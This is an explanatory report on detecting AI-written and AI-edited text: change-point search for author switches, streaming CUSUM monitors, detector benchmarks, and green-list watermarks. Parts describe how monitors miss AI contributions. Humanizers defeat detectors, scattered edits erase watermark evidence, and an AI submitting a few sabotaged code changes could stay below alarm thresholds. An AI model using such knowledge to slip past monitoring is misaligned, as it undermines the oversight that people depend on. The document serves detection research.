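Some changes of author are too faint to locate. Let g be the gap between the average AI score and the average human score, σ the standard deviation of a sentence's score, and m the number of sentences in the shortest passage. Li and colleagues prove that their search works, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

g² × m ≥ c × σ² × log(N/δ)

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. In words, the gap has to be large enough, or the shortest passage long enough, to stand out from the noise. The search then finds the right number of boundaries and misplaces each one by at most a constant times

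σ² × log(N/δ) / g²

sentences. For the unweighted method, σ has to describe the noisiest sentence in the document, so a single very short sentence can spoil the guarantee. The weighted method replaces m/σ² with the sum of 1/σ² over the sentences in the shortest passage, which is never smaller. It limits the total weight of the misplaced sentences in the same way. If variance is inversely proportional to length, this amounts to a limit on the number of misplaced words.

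They also prove a lower bound. For a document with one boundary, no method that uses these scores can guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, an error smaller than a constant times

σ² × log(1/δ) / g²

If δ is set to 1/N, this matches the weighted method's error apart from the constants. The weighted method is therefore minimax optimal, meaning no other method has a substantially smaller worst-case error.

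The unspecified constants prevent exact predictions, but setting them to 1 shows the scale. In a document of 100 sentences, with σ = 1 and δ = 1/100, a gap of half a standard deviation leaves the boundary uncertain by 4.6/0.25, or about 18 sentences, and a gap of one standard deviation leaves it uncertain by about 5. With a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, the uncertainty is about 115 sentences, more than the whole document, so the scores give almost no information about where the author changed.

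A simpler calculation, which needs no unspecified constants, suggests the figure of 18 is reasonable. Suppose the monitor has narrowed the boundary to two places 18 sentences apart. Only the sentences between them can help distinguish the two. If the sentences' scores follow bell curves and the gap between the two authors' average scores is half a standard deviation, the monitor will pick the wrong place about one time in seven.

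The writer in the earlier example who slightly favoured likely words scored 2.9 over a 200-word passage. Over a 20-word sentence, the same preference gives an average score of about 0.9, so the boundary would be uncertain by five or six sentences. That uncertainty could easily mislead someone deciding whether the AI wrote a particular paragraph.

More text doesn't help much in locating the boundary, because sentences far from it give no information about its exact position. But AI sentences are much easier to detect when they are all together. In the earlier example of a 10,000-sentence document, detection took about 585 scattered AI sentences. A rough calculation with a gap of half a standard deviation and the same error rates gives a little over 100 if they are together. The number needed then grows with the logarithm of the document's length instead of its square root.

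The lower bound holds only for a fixed detector score, so it limits what anyone can learn from a given list of scores but not what they could learn from the text. A detector that doubled the gap without adding noise would cut the blur to a quarter, from 18 sentences to fewer than 5. Li and colleagues propose improving the score by having the detector read all the sentences on each side of a cut together. This lets it use context that it misses when it scores sentences one at a time, but it has to run again for every stretch the search considers.

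The proofs of these bounds assume that sentence scores are independent. Li and colleagues extend their guarantee to correlated scores if the correlation fades quickly enough with distance. The required signal and the possible error both grow by a factor that depends on how slowly the correlation fades.

### Tests on documents with one boundary

Li and colleagues tested their methods on 100 Wikipedia passages, 100 news articles and 100 stories. They kept part of each document and had an AI model write the rest, with the change at a random point. They scored the text with AdaDetectGPT, a trained variant of Fast-DetectGPT.

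They measured errors with WindowDiff, which slides a window along the document and compares the number of reported boundaries inside it with the true number. The standard score is the fraction of windows where the two numbers differ, so 0 is perfect and 1 means every window is wrong.

| Method | Wikipedia | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted CUSUM | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
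| Majority vote among nearby sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Topic segmentation | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Each sentence judged alone | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Asking the AI model that wrote the text | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Pooling evidence across sentences helps. Judging each sentence alone produced an average of more than 13 boundaries per story, although each story had only one. Weighting made little difference here, but in a separate test on stories it reduced the error from 0.36 to 0.25 for one AI model and from 0.45 to 0.37 for another.

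The results on the stories also show a weakness in WindowDiff, which can give a fairly low error to a program that never reports a boundary. TextTiling, a topic segmentation program that detects changes in vocabulary rather than AI text, reported no boundaries in any of the 100 stories, yet its error of 0.31 was close to the 0.28 of the best methods. This happens because most windows don't contain the true boundary. In a document of 40 sentences with one boundary, the usual window is ten sentences wide, so only about ten of the 30 windows contain the boundary. A program that never reports a boundary gets the other 20 right and has an error of about 0.33.

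The weighted method made the opposite mistake and reported too many boundaries, an average of about 2.7 per news article and 3.6 per story. Raising its threshold corrects this but can leave it reporting almost none. On stories continued by the model GPT-5-mini, the method had its lowest error, 0.29, at the strictest threshold Li and colleagues tried, where it found about one boundary per hundred stories.

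Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) rescored the weighted method in *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* and got higher errors of 0.28 on Wikipedia passages, 0.37 on news and 0.53 on stories. They counted every cut, whereas the original figures probably leave out cuts between segments with the same label. By this stricter count, the method does worse on stories than a program that reports nothing.

They also proposed a method that limits the influence of extreme scores, such as those from rare words or equations. On news articles with one boundary, it found the right number of boundaries in most articles and had an F1 of 0.76. F1 combines the fraction of reported boundaries that are correct with the fraction of true boundaries that the method finds. A reported boundary counted as correct if it was within one sentence of the true one. On stories, the F1 was only 0.32. Across all their tests, the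 new method reduced WindowDiff by 18% compared with the weighted method, but average F1 fell from 0.29 to 0.13 because the new method often reported no boundary. A lower WindowDiff therefore doesn't necessarily mean a monitor will find more of the places where the author changes.

### Tests with frequent changes

Author changes are harder to find in real co-writing sessions. Li and colleagues also tested their methods on the CoAuthor sessions, where each sentence was labeled human, AI or collaborative. Both CUSUM methods had an error of 0.36, compared with 0.39 for SegFormer, a program trained on other CoAuthor sessions, and 0.66 for topic segmentation.

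These figures suggest that the CUSUM methods work, but the stricter scoring by Tian and colleagues doesn't support that conclusion. The weighted method's error was 0.488, almost the same as the 0.489 for reporting no boundaries. The test sessions averaged 24 sentences and more than ten changes of label, so a typical passage was about two sentences long. With the constants set to 1, the signal condition for a passage that short requires a gap of at least 1.3 standard deviations, and probably more. The weighted method reported only about a quarter as many boundaries as there were. Its F1 of 0.30 is less impressive than it may seem, because the boundaries were so close together that even a randomly placed cut would usually fall within one sentence of a true one.

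In text this finely mixed, the correct boundaries depend on how a boundary is defined. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) first fixes the number of times authorship switches, then chooses the positions that assign the fewest tokens to the wrong author. If a writer accepted an AI suggestion and changed a few words, the whole suggestion can count as AI text or be split up, depending on the number of switches allowed.

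A larger test in Chinese suggests that the number of boundaries the weighted method reports may depend only weakly on the true number. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of human texts with AI text and ran the method on 7,362 of the resulting documents. When AI had written only the ending, there was one boundary, but the method reported about 4.4 on average. When AI had written several separate passages, there were about five boundaries, and the method reported about 3.9. Its F1 was 0.17 for documents with one boundary and about 0.40 for the others, probably because a reported boundary is more likely to match a true one by chance when there are more of them.

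Yang, Luo and colleagues also tested a language model trained to label authorship, which tended to miss boundaries instead. When the AI had written a short ending, the model found no boundary in 71% of documents and had an F1 of 0.004. For longer endings, its F1 rose to 0.34. Over the whole test, the two methods had almost the same F1, 0.28 and 0.29, despite their opposite faults. For a monitor, the choice between them would depend on whether false alarms or missed passages do more harm.

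### Documents without a boundary

A useful method must also recognize when a document has only one author. *LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) included this case in a test of 1,000 stories and news articles. People wrote one-fifth of them entirely. The rest contained one or two passages by GPT-5.5, and the author changed up to three times in each.

Their method, also called LA-CPD, chooses all the cuts in a document together. It favors segments whose sentences have similar scores, and places to cut where the average score of about six sentences on one side differs from that of about six on the other. This makes one odd sentence less likely to cause a cut. The method finds the best set of cuts for each number from zero to three, then chooses among those sets with a formula that penalizes extra cuts.

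LA-CPD labelled 79.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 74.7% for a version of Li and colleagues' weighted method with a similar penalty. Both used the same sentence scores, so the improvement came from the segmentation. WindowDiff, a measure of segmentation error, fell from 0.270 to 0.231. Accuracy is a generous measure here, because another method in the test labelled 71.3% of sentences correctly while locating almost none of the AI passages.

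About half of the improvement came from the fully human documents, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 90.7%. On mixed documents, it rose from about 73.8% to 76.8%. LA-CPD was weakest at finding a single AI passage in the middle of human text, with an F1 of 0.34. A reported passage counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one.

LA-CPD was 90.7% accurate on human documents, so it labelled 9.3% of their sentences as AI text. These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because once the method makes a cut, it has to label the higher-scoring side as AI. A false boundary in a human-written essay therefore mislabels a whole passage. If each false alarm mislabelled half a document, about 19% of the human documents would contain one, which is far too many for a monitor that checks mostly honest work.

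Yang, Mao and colleagues considered testing documents written entirely by AI but didn't generate any. When LA-CPD finds no boundary, it labels every sentence human, so it would mislabel an entire AI-written report if it correctly found no boundary. A monitor would need a separate whole-document detector to avoid this error.

Choosing the number of boundaries is a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave LA-CPD the true number, its accuracy rose to 86.6%. The gain was larger on a set of Wikipedia-based passages with text by a different AI model, from 55.2% to 89.4%. Real monitors rarely have this information, though they would if, for example, a student admitted to using a chatbot for only the conclusion.

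### Work that arrives as a stream

Some work arrives one piece at a time. A programmer may submit code changes for months before starting to hand the job to an AI system, and a monitor would ideally detect the change of author soon afterwards. At first it can't compare the work from before and after the change, because there is almost no work from after it.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for this situation, also called CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

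1. For each new item, calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the item looks more like AI work and negative if it looks more like the person's.
2. Add it to the total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

In the example of sentence openings, "However" adds 0.69 to the total, "But" subtracts 0.92 and "Yet" adds nothing. The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The total therefore keeps returning to zero while the person is writing, and tends to climb once the AI takes over. Without the reset, months of human work would build up a large negative total, which the AI's work would have to cancel before the monitor could raise an alarm.

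A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved how the two are related when false alarms are rare:

average delay ≈ log(average number of items between false alarms) / D

where D is the KL divergence per item when the AI is writing. Page's test achieves this delay, and Lorden showed that in the limit of very rare false alarms, no other test can do better in the worst case.

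Suppose a company will accept one false alarm per 10,000 code changes, and the divergence between AI and human changes is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the detection delay is about 9.21/0.05, or 184 changes. A team that submits 20 changes a day would take more than nine working days to produce that many. The formula tends to overestimate the delay when false alarms are not extremely rare. If the scores follow bell curves, a more exact approximation gives about 105 changes, which is still more than a week's work.

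By the same formula, cutting false alarms to one per 100,000 changes would add only about 46 changes to the delay. Mixing human and AI work lengthens the delay much more. If the AI writes a random half of the changes after the switch, the divergence falls to roughly a quarter of its previous value, and the delay rises from 184 changes to more than 700. An AI system that contributes 50 changes and then stops will probably never trigger an alarm.

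These figures assume that the monitor has accurate models of how the person and the AI each write, and that the items are independent. Successive code changes often belong to the same task, so a run of routine configuration files could push the total up without any change of author. A profile of the person's earlier code changes of each type would help.

The delay matters most if the monitor is looking for harm, because one sabotaged change can do its damage long before the total reaches the threshold. The formula also applies to a switch from harmless to sabotaged changes, with D measured between the two. After an alarm, reviewers can estimate when the switch happened from the last time the total was zero. They can then check everything submitted since, although the company may already be running that code.

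## How accurate are detectors on mixed and AI-edited text?

Commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on passages that a person or an AI wrote alone. They do much worse when both have worked on a text, partly because people disagree about what the right answer is.

### Passages with a single author

Jabarian and Imas (2025) report some of the best results in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Their corpus has 1,992 passages in six genres: news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. They matched verified human text with text by four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on RoBERTa.

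In BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Pangram almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text on medium and long passages. On short ones, its error rates generally stayed below 1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, though it missed 2% of Gemini's restaurant reviews. OriginalityAI and GPTZero also wrongly flagged no more than 1% of longer human texts, but they performed poorly on very short passages and against humanizers, tools that disguise AI text. The open-source detector did far worse, with open-source tools misclassifying up to 78% of human text, according to a university summary of the study.

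A detector's error rates depend on its threshold, so Jabarian and Imas compare detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. They adjust each detector's threshold until its false positive rate is no higher than the cap, then compare how much AI text each one still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram remained accurate at detecting AI text.

A cap that low is hard to verify on a corpus of this size. If a detector flags none of n human passages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 332 passages, a sixth of the corpus, that is 0.9%, so zero false positives in one genre would not show that a detector meets the cap in that genre. Adjusting the threshold on the same passages used to measure the result also tends to make a detector look slightly more accurate than it is.

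Epoch AI, a research organisation, found similarly low error rates in a separate test. The test used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release, and The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. When an AI wrote from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than 0.7% of its passages, but detection rates fell sharply when the AI was given samples of an author's writing to imitate. Pangram and GPTZero can also return a verdict of "Mixed". Epoch AI counted that verdict on an AI passage as a miss because none of its passages were mixed, but someone who only wanted to know whether an AI was involved would count it as a success.

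### Published abstracts and AI rewrites of them

Two of the same detectors performed much worse in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. They had Gemini 3 Flash make three new versions of each: a rewrite of the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article as context, and a fresh abstract from the article. They then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged.

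| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| AI rewrite with the article as context | 80% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| New AI abstract from the article | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 2% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

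In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged no abstracts from before ChatGPT and caught 97% of those that an AI had written from the article. These were the texts most like the ones Jabarian and Imas tested, and the results agree with theirs. The two studies' conclusions differ mainly because Karr and colleagues also tested edited text, for which the correct label is debatable.

Pangram flagged 64% of the 2013–15 abstracts that Gemini rewrote. The findings and arguments in these abstracts are the researchers' own, but much of the wording is the AI's. Karr and colleagues therefore report the 64% both as a false positive rate, counting the rewrites as human, and as power (the share of AI texts detected), counting them as AI. Pangram is good at recognizing that an AI has reworked an abstract, with an AUROC of 0.98 for telling the rewrites from the originals. Whether its flags are mistakes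 depends on what the institution forbids.

Karr and colleagues describe the rewrites as a stand-in for editing that guidelines allow, and conclude that detectors penalise acceptable behaviour. However, their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes. Many institutions that allow grammar correction might not allow such rewriting. The study therefore doesn't show how likely a detector is to flag students who use AI only to correct punctuation.

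The flags on recent published abstracts are also ambiguous, since nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which suggests that detectors may be biased against some fields. This is weak evidence of bias, because the analysis pooled published abstracts with AI rewrites, and the AI may have added the long words. The older abstracts are evidence against bias, since neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15. Unless writing in those fields has changed for other reasons, much of the increase since then probably comes from AI use.

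Karr and colleagues found that the humanizer Undetectable AI defeated Pangram almost completely, while Jabarian and Imas found that another humanizer, StealthGPT, had little effect on it. The texts and possibly the detector versions also differed, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, and the average length rose from 180 words to 229. But if the humanized text is usable, a student who has an AI write an essay and then runs it through a humanizer is much less likely to be flagged than one who openly asks an AI to improve a draft.

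### Six kinds of joint authorship

By 2024, researchers had used a collection called MixSet to show that detectors did poorly on mixed text, especially after subtle revisions. Mixed text was still a problem in December 2026, when the chief executive of Pangram, an AI-text detector, said it was the detector's hardest case.

The 2025 contest that Bevendorff and colleagues describe had separate tasks for pure and mixed text, so results on the two can be compared. In the pure-text task, every text was entirely human or entirely AI, though some authors had tried to disguise their style. Macko's winning system wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts as AI and missed 1.8% of AI texts.

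In the second task, detectors had to sort texts into six categories of human and AI authorship. Teams trained their systems on about 289,000 labelled texts and tested them on 141,000 more. The organizers ranked 22 entries by macro-recall, the fraction of texts in each category that a system labels correctly, averaged over the six categories. Random guessing would score about 17%. The organizers' baseline scored 48%, and the winning system, again by Macko, scored 64%. The table shows the winner's results in each category.

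| True category | Correctly labelled | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 63% | Human, then AI-polished (33%) |
| Human, then AI-polished | 85% | AI, then AI-humanized (6%) |
| AI, then AI-humanized | 68% | Human, then AI-polished (24%) |
| Human opening, AI continuation | 74% | AI, then AI-humanized (13%) |
| Deeply mixed passages | 95% | Human, then AI-polished (2%) |
| AI, then human-edited | 2% | Human, then AI-polished (39%) |

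The winner mistook a third of human texts for AI-polished ones. If the five categories with AI involvement are merged into one, it caught 96% of those texts but also flagged 37% of human texts. The two tasks used different texts, and the second task's ranking gave no extra weight to false positives, so the rise from 0.6% to 37% isn't a precise measure of how much harder mixed text is. Still, a human text is much easier to tell from a fully generated one than from a human text that an AI has polished.

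About a quarter of humanized texts also passed as polished human writing. This mistake would matter a lot to a university that allows polishing but bans humanizing.

No team's system identified more than 10% of the AI text that a person had edited. When the winning system labeled a text as human-edited AI text, it was right only 3% of the time, hardly better than choosing texts at random. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that human edits hide where the text came from. That is plausible, but the systems also had little chance to learn this category, because it made up only 0.5% of the training texts.

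The 95% for deeply mixed text is surprising, given how hard it is to find where the author changes. All the test texts in this category came from a single collection of essays and news articles, so the systems may have recognized features of the collection rather than the mixture itself.

Accuracy also varied between collections. The winner correctly labelled 97% of texts in one set of academic peer reviews but only 40% in a set of the organizers' everyday writing, including emails, student reports and software documentation. No team reached 50% on the everyday texts. That set had only 1,115 texts, but it is probably closer to the text a workplace monitor would check.

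### Most words right, most passages missed

A detector can also label each word instead of the whole document. In *DAMASHA*, Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether such detectors can find AI passages after someone has tampered with the text. They gathered 95,859 mixed texts. In some, a person or an AI took over from the other, and in others AI sentences replaced random human ones. They then made six altered copies of each text, with changes such as misspellings, invisible characters and swapped capital letters.

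Teja and colleagues built a detector that combines two language models with measures of style, including punctuation and variety of vocabulary. It labelled 98% of tokens correctly but found only 46% of the AI passages, even by a lenient standard. GPTZero, which they adapted to score the text in pieces, found 22%.

The lenient standard counts an AI-written passage as found if it and the passage the detector marks share at least 30% of all the words they cover. Suppose an AI wrote words 101 to 200 and the detector marks words 151 to 250. The two passages share 50 of the 150 words they cover, or 33%, so the AI's passage counts as found even though a human wrote half the marked words. When the required overlap was 90%, the new detector still found 37% of passages, but GPTZero found fewer than 1%.

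A detector can have high token accuracy and still miss most AI passages, because missing a short passage mislabels only a few words. For example, a 1,000-word document might contain one AI passage of 400 words and two of 10 words each. A detector that flags only the 400-word passage labels 98% of the words correctly but finds just one of the three passages.

The detector also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it marked matched a true AI passage by the lenient standard. Its results also depended on whether the training texts had been tampered with in similar ways. When Teja and colleagues trained it only on texts that combined all the tricks and tested it on texts with one trick each, it found 33% of the AI passages.

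### Why edited text may have no right label

Each word in these texts has a known author, which isn't true of a text that an AI has edited throughout, such as the earlier paragraph paraphrased with synonyms. For that kind of text, there may be no correct label for a detector to give. Jabarian and Imas also point out that it may be hard to distinguish uses of AI that an institution wants to encourage, such as grammar correction, from other uses.

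One response is to use more informative labels. *Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li and colleagues, uses four classes that separately record who created a text and who edited it. But the more steps a document goes through, the more classes it needs. For the everyday texts in the contest, people wrote drafts, had GPT-4o polish them, and then revised the results. None of the contest's six categories describes that sequence.

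Even an unlimited number of categories wouldn't let a detector tell different histories apart if they can lead to the same text. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026) imagines two researchers. The first has an AI construct an argument and accepts it without examining it. The second develops and criticizes the same argument through a long dialogue with the AI. Each then asks the AI to write up the argument, and they get identical wording. A rule about who chose the words would treat the researchers alike, but a rule about who did the thinking would have to distinguish them, which no detector could do from the text. In terms of the earlier theorems, if two histories produce the same texts equally often, the total variation distance between their text distributions is zero.

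Using a detector becomes a problem when an institution treats a result about wording as evidence of a person's effort or honesty. A publisher who wants to know only whether the wording resembles an AI's can use one without knowing how the text was written.

### Editing leaves its own pattern

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether edited text is a diluted form of generated text and found that editing changes different features. If it were a diluted form, edited text would be easier to detect, because a detector could use the same features for both, with a lower threshold for editing.

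They first compared about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts, from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories, using 14 simple measures of style. Lexical diversity and entropy separated the two groups most consistently. Lexical diversity is higher when a text repeats words less. Entropy here measures how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, not a model's uncertainty about the next token. On average, AI text scored about two standard deviations above human text in lexical diversity and one above it in entropy.

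Next, they had three AI models edit 1,000 human-written documents using 31 instructions, which ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail. Each instruction came in three versions that asked for different amounts of change. After setting aside 20 documents to train a classifier, they had 273,420 edited texts to compare with the originals.

Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly, and it lowered entropy rather than raising it. Its main effect was to lower lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Lexical density was of little use for recognizing generated text, so a detector trained only on generated text would rely on the wrong features when checking edited text.

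Shan and colleagues then compared a classifier based on the 14 measures with *EditLens*, Thai and colleagues' detector for estimating how much an AI has edited a text. The table shows the AUROC for each and for the average of their scores.

| Texts to tell apart | Style measures | *EditLens* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
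| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The style measures easily distinguish edited text from generated text, but they are much worse at distinguishing edited text from human text. Editing reduced lexical density by 3.1 standard deviations, but Shan and colleagues calculated that figure by comparing each edited text with its own original, which a monitor usually doesn't have.

As an invented example, suppose AI editing lowers the proportion of content words by 3 percentage points on average, and the size of the fall varies between documents with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average fall is then 3 standard deviations, which would be obvious to anyone with both versions. But suppose the proportion also varies between human documents, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A monitor with only the edited version can't distinguish text from which the AI removed content words from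 text by a person who never used many, and a detector based on this measure alone would have an AUROC of about 0.66.

*EditLens* did much better, catching 91% of edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%. But the test was favourable because Shan and colleagues took their editing instructions from Thai and colleagues, so *EditLens* may have learned from very similar edits. The edited texts also all came from the same 1,000 originals and only three models. GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, while the other two tended to lower it. This fits Shan and colleagues' conclusion that editors have no consistent footprint, which also means that a detector trained on today's editing models may not work on future ones.

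### Measuring how much an AI changed

*EditLens* and *MixDetect* estimate the extent of AI editing instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *EditLens* gives the whole text one score, while *MixDetect* scores each word and combines the results into the overall magnitude described earlier.

Such scores can still sort texts into categories if the user sets two thresholds. Bao and colleagues, who built *MixDetect*, did this to separate human, AI-edited and fully generated text. They chose the thresholds on one set of texts and kept them fixed for the others. The table gives macro-F1, an average over the three classes that missed texts and wrong labels both lower. A perfect score is 1.

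| Detector | Texts like those used in training | Emails | Text from an unfamiliar AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MixDetect* | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| *EditLens* | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| *Fast-DetectGPT* | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Both new detectors did far better than *Fast-DetectGPT*, which was designed only to separate human from generated text. The result for *EditLens* on emails shows that thresholds chosen for one kind of writing may not suit another. Macro-F1 doesn't measure how many human texts a detector flags as AI, so an institution would need to measure that separately before using these scores to accuse anyone.

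The scores only roughly reflect the amount of editing. In one test, AI models polished human texts to four requested degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major". The average overall magnitude rose from 0.09 to 0.32, but the correlation between individual scores and requested degrees was 0.58 for *MixDetect* and 0.47 for *EditLens*. Some of this scatter probably comes from the editing models, which may make large changes when asked for minor ones. On a different set of edits, the correlation between *MixDetect*'s score and the measured amount of change was 0.72. With a correlation of that size, the score can help rank a large collection of documents, but it can't reliably show that one student's essay had more AI editing than another's.

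*MixDetect* was also fairly good at locating edits. A word that the AI had changed scored higher than an unchanged one about 89% of the time, but this figure pools words from different texts, so it may partly reflect the detector's ability to tell which texts were heavily edited. The detector was worse at estimating how much a word had changed, with a correlation of only 0.38 between predicted and actual intensity among substituted words.

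A detector of AI editing should not react to ordinary human revision. Bao and colleagues tested this on 86 sets of essays, each with a first draft, a human revision and an AI-edited version. The average magnitude was 0.011 for both human versions and 0.59 for the AI-edited versions, which scored highest in every set. This is encouraging, but 86 sets are too few to establish a false positive rate below about 3%.

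Results were less clear when a person edited AI text. The score fell in 97% of cases after professional writers revised AI passages in one collection, but in only 67% after human experts edited those in another. A drop makes sense if the score measures how much of the wording looks like an AI's. But a text with a low score could then be human writing that an AI edited lightly or AI writing that a person reworked heavily, and a teacher might treat those very differently.

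### The same sentence in different surroundings

Many detectors highlight the sentences they classify as AI-written. Informal trials that Las Vergnas ran with Pangram in November 2026 suggest that these highlights are not evidence about those particular sentences, though users may read them that way. In one trial, a researcher's 980-word passage scored 11% AI. A version revised and expanded to 1,413 words with GPT's help scored 50%, and some sentences changed category although their wording had not.

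Reordering paragraphs also changed the scores. An English text written entirely by an AI scored 89% AI in its original order, and 65% and 79% in two others, all of which are too low. In another trial, removing four subheadings from an AI's French translation of a scientific abstract lowered its score from 50% to 32%.

These trials don't give an error rate. Las Vergnas chose the texts, tested only one detector and didn't document every input or repeat every run. Pangram's documentation also lists AI translations among the material the detector isn't designed for. Changes to some texts barely affected their scores, and three AI-written abstracts still scored 100% after changes to their syntax, punctuation and sentence length.

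A detector can reasonably let surrounding text affect a sentence's label, for the same reason that change-point methods pool neighbouring sentences. If a sentence on its own is equally likely to come from a person or an AI, but the sentences around it clearly come from one of them, it probably comes from the same source. The label is then a judgment about a stretch of text, so highlighting a sentence is weak evidence about who wrote that sentence.

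This is a particular problem for mixed documents, where neighbouring sentences may have different authors. A detector can flag a person's sentence because an AI revised the paragraph around it, or miss an AI's sentence in a long human report. Las Vergnas may have found an example of the second error. Pangram rated a published article as 93% human, even though the article attributed many of its passages to ChatGPT. However, the article also contained a good deal of other material, including references and editorial text.

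*MixDetect*, which scores individual words, is sensitive in the same way, but less so. When professional writers edited parts of AI passages, the average score fell by 0.31 in the parts they changed and by 0.11 in the parts they left alone.

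## Can watermarks or records of the writing process supply the missing evidence?

The limits described so far apply to a monitor that has only the finished text. A monitor can do better if it also has the secret key to a watermark or a record of how people and AI systems produced the document. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer puts into AI text as the model generates it.

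### What the finished text leaves out

A document's full history includes every prompt, draft, paste and deletion that led to the final version. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality implies that the final text can never reveal more about its origin than this history does. Anyone who has the history can discard everything except the last version and run a text detector on that, so having the history can't make the best detector worse. In terms of the total variation distance T between human and AI authorship,

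T(final texts) ≤ T(full histories)

Las Vergnas describes two researchers who used an AI differently but ended up with identical wording. The distance between their final texts is 0, but the distance between their histories is 1, the maximum, because only one history contains a long dialogue with the AI.

Real records cover only part of the history, so they usually fall between these extremes. The earlier limit on a monitor's power still applies, but T is now the distance between the records that human and AI authorship leave.

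### How a green-list watermark works

One of the simplest watermarks divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, describe this design and two others. It works in five steps:

1. Before the model writes a token, its software combines a secret key with the preceding token to produce a number that looks random.
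2. The software uses this number to put part of the vocabulary, here half, on a green list. The rest is red.
3. It multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, here 3, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If green tokens had a combined probability of 50%, they now have 75%.
4. The model draws its next token from the altered probabilities.
5. Later, a detector that has the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens.

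People who don't know the key choose green tokens about half the time. The detector measures any excess in standard deviations, as a z-score:

z = (green tokens − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of tokens and γ is the green fraction of the vocabulary. Suppose an AI writes 200 tokens and 140 are green. A person would be expected to produce 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 40/7.1, or 5.7. Fewer than one human passage in 100 million would score that high.

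Suppose a person replaces the second half of the passage. The AI's 100 tokens include about 70 green ones and the person's 100 include about 50, for a total of 120. The z-score falls by half, to 2.8, and about one human passage in 350 would score at least as high. To reach 5.7 again with the same mixture, the detector would need 800 tokens, because halving the AI's share quadruples the length required, as it does for other faint signals.

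Scattered edits weaken the evidence more because the green list at each position depends on the preceding token. Changing one token therefore also spoils the evidence from the next. If the person replaces a random half of the tokens, only about a quarter of positions keep both the original token and the one before it, and z falls to about 1.4.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two watermarks now in use, OpenAI's textGrain and the SynthID-Text watermark used by Google and Anthropic, depend on the four preceding tokens. If only a random half of the original tokens remained, one position in 32 would keep its own token and the four before it. This fits a result Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. If those changes fell at random, only about 24% of positions would keep their own word and the four before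 it.

### Why predictable text carries little watermark

A watermark can only influence a choice that the model might have made differently. If the model gives one token a probability of 99%, tripling the weight of green tokens hardly matters, because the model will almost certainly write that token whatever its colour. Averaged over both possible colours of that token, the chance of writing a green token rises from 50% to only 50.7%.

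In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), only one word can correctly follow "Principia" in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark, because the AI chooses only a few corrections and the person chose the rest of the words.

Much computer code is predictable in the same way, because a program may fail if one symbol is wrong. Suppose 80% of the tokens in a program are forced and the other 20% are green three-quarters of the time. Then 55% of all tokens are green, and the detector would need about 3,200 tokens to reach the z-score of 5.7 that it got from 200 tokens of prose. Comments and arbitrary names offer more choice, but a programmer can change them without affecting what the program does.

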